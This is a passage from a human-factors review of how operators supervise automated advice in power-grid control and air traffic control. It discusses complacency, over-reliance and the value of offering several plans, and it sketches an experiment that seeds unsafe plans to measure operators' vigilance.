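Suppose each check takes 20 seconds and one proposal in 200 is wrong. A supervisor who checks every proposal and never misses an error spends about 67 minutes on each error found. If the system improves until only one proposal in 2,000 is wrong, that time rises to about 11 hours. The system is now safer, but the supervisor has less reason to expect any given check to find an error and gets less practice at spotting errors. If the supervisor stops checking, every remaining error gets through.

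The MUFASA controllers accepted more advice in busy traffic than in quiet, which is consistent with this concern, but all of that advice was supposed to work. To measure over-reliance, researchers need to include wrong advice and count how often people accept it when they would have done better alone.

In the tutoring study, the teacher had too many suggestions to consider and rejected good ones, so overload does not always lead to approval. How an overloaded supervisor responds may depend on which response feels safer. A robot that stays silent for a moment does little harm, whereas a controller who rejects a heading still has to separate two aircraft.

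### Whether a choice keeps people thinking

The designers of GridOptions reply to this objection that an operator can accept a single recommendation without thinking about it, but has to compare several options to choose one. Comparing them also shows the operator what each plan gives up, and an operator who dislikes one plan can choose another instead of ignoring the tool. Viebahn and colleagues and Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that this approach reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, but neither paper tests this claim.

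The recordings offer some support, since the three operators did look at the details of several plans. But the operators knew that researchers were watching, and they had no competing work. After a year of normal shifts, an operator might simply pick the plan at the top of the table. The order of the table would then act as an unintended recommendation.

People offered several solutions may also use the choice to avoid unfamiliar ones, as air traffic controllers did when they searched CORA's list for the solution they already preferred. This keeps them involved, but any better solution on the list goes unused, and the search takes time that a controller may not have.

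A varied set of proposals gives little protection against an error that affects them all. GridOptions calculates all its plans from the same forecast and grid model. If the forecast underestimates tomorrow's solar power, 20 plans that use different substations may all look safer than they are. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that such forecasts are usually imperfect, and suggest checking plans afterwards against real measurements.

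The evidence for letting supervisors amend proposals has a similar gap. The MAHALO controllers who adjusted the advice were clearly not just approving what they saw, but the experiment included no deliberately bad advice, so it could not show whether amending helps people catch mistakes. A controller can also adjust a heading by a few degrees without considering whether the system has chosen the right aircraft to turn.

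A direct test would give one group of operators a single plan to accept or reject, a second group the same plan with the option to amend it, and a third group several plans to choose from, including that one. The researchers would occasionally make the shared plan unsafe, for example by using an outdated limit for one line, and leave enough information on the screen for a careful operator to notice. They would also need to include good but unfamiliar plans, because otherwise a group that rejected everything unfamiliar would look vigilant.

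This test would be hard to run at TenneT. Eight operators are too few to divide into three groups, so each would have to try all three designs and see several unsafe plans. If unsafe plans appeared often enough to produce reliable results, the operators would learn to expect them and check more carefully than they do on an ordinary evening.
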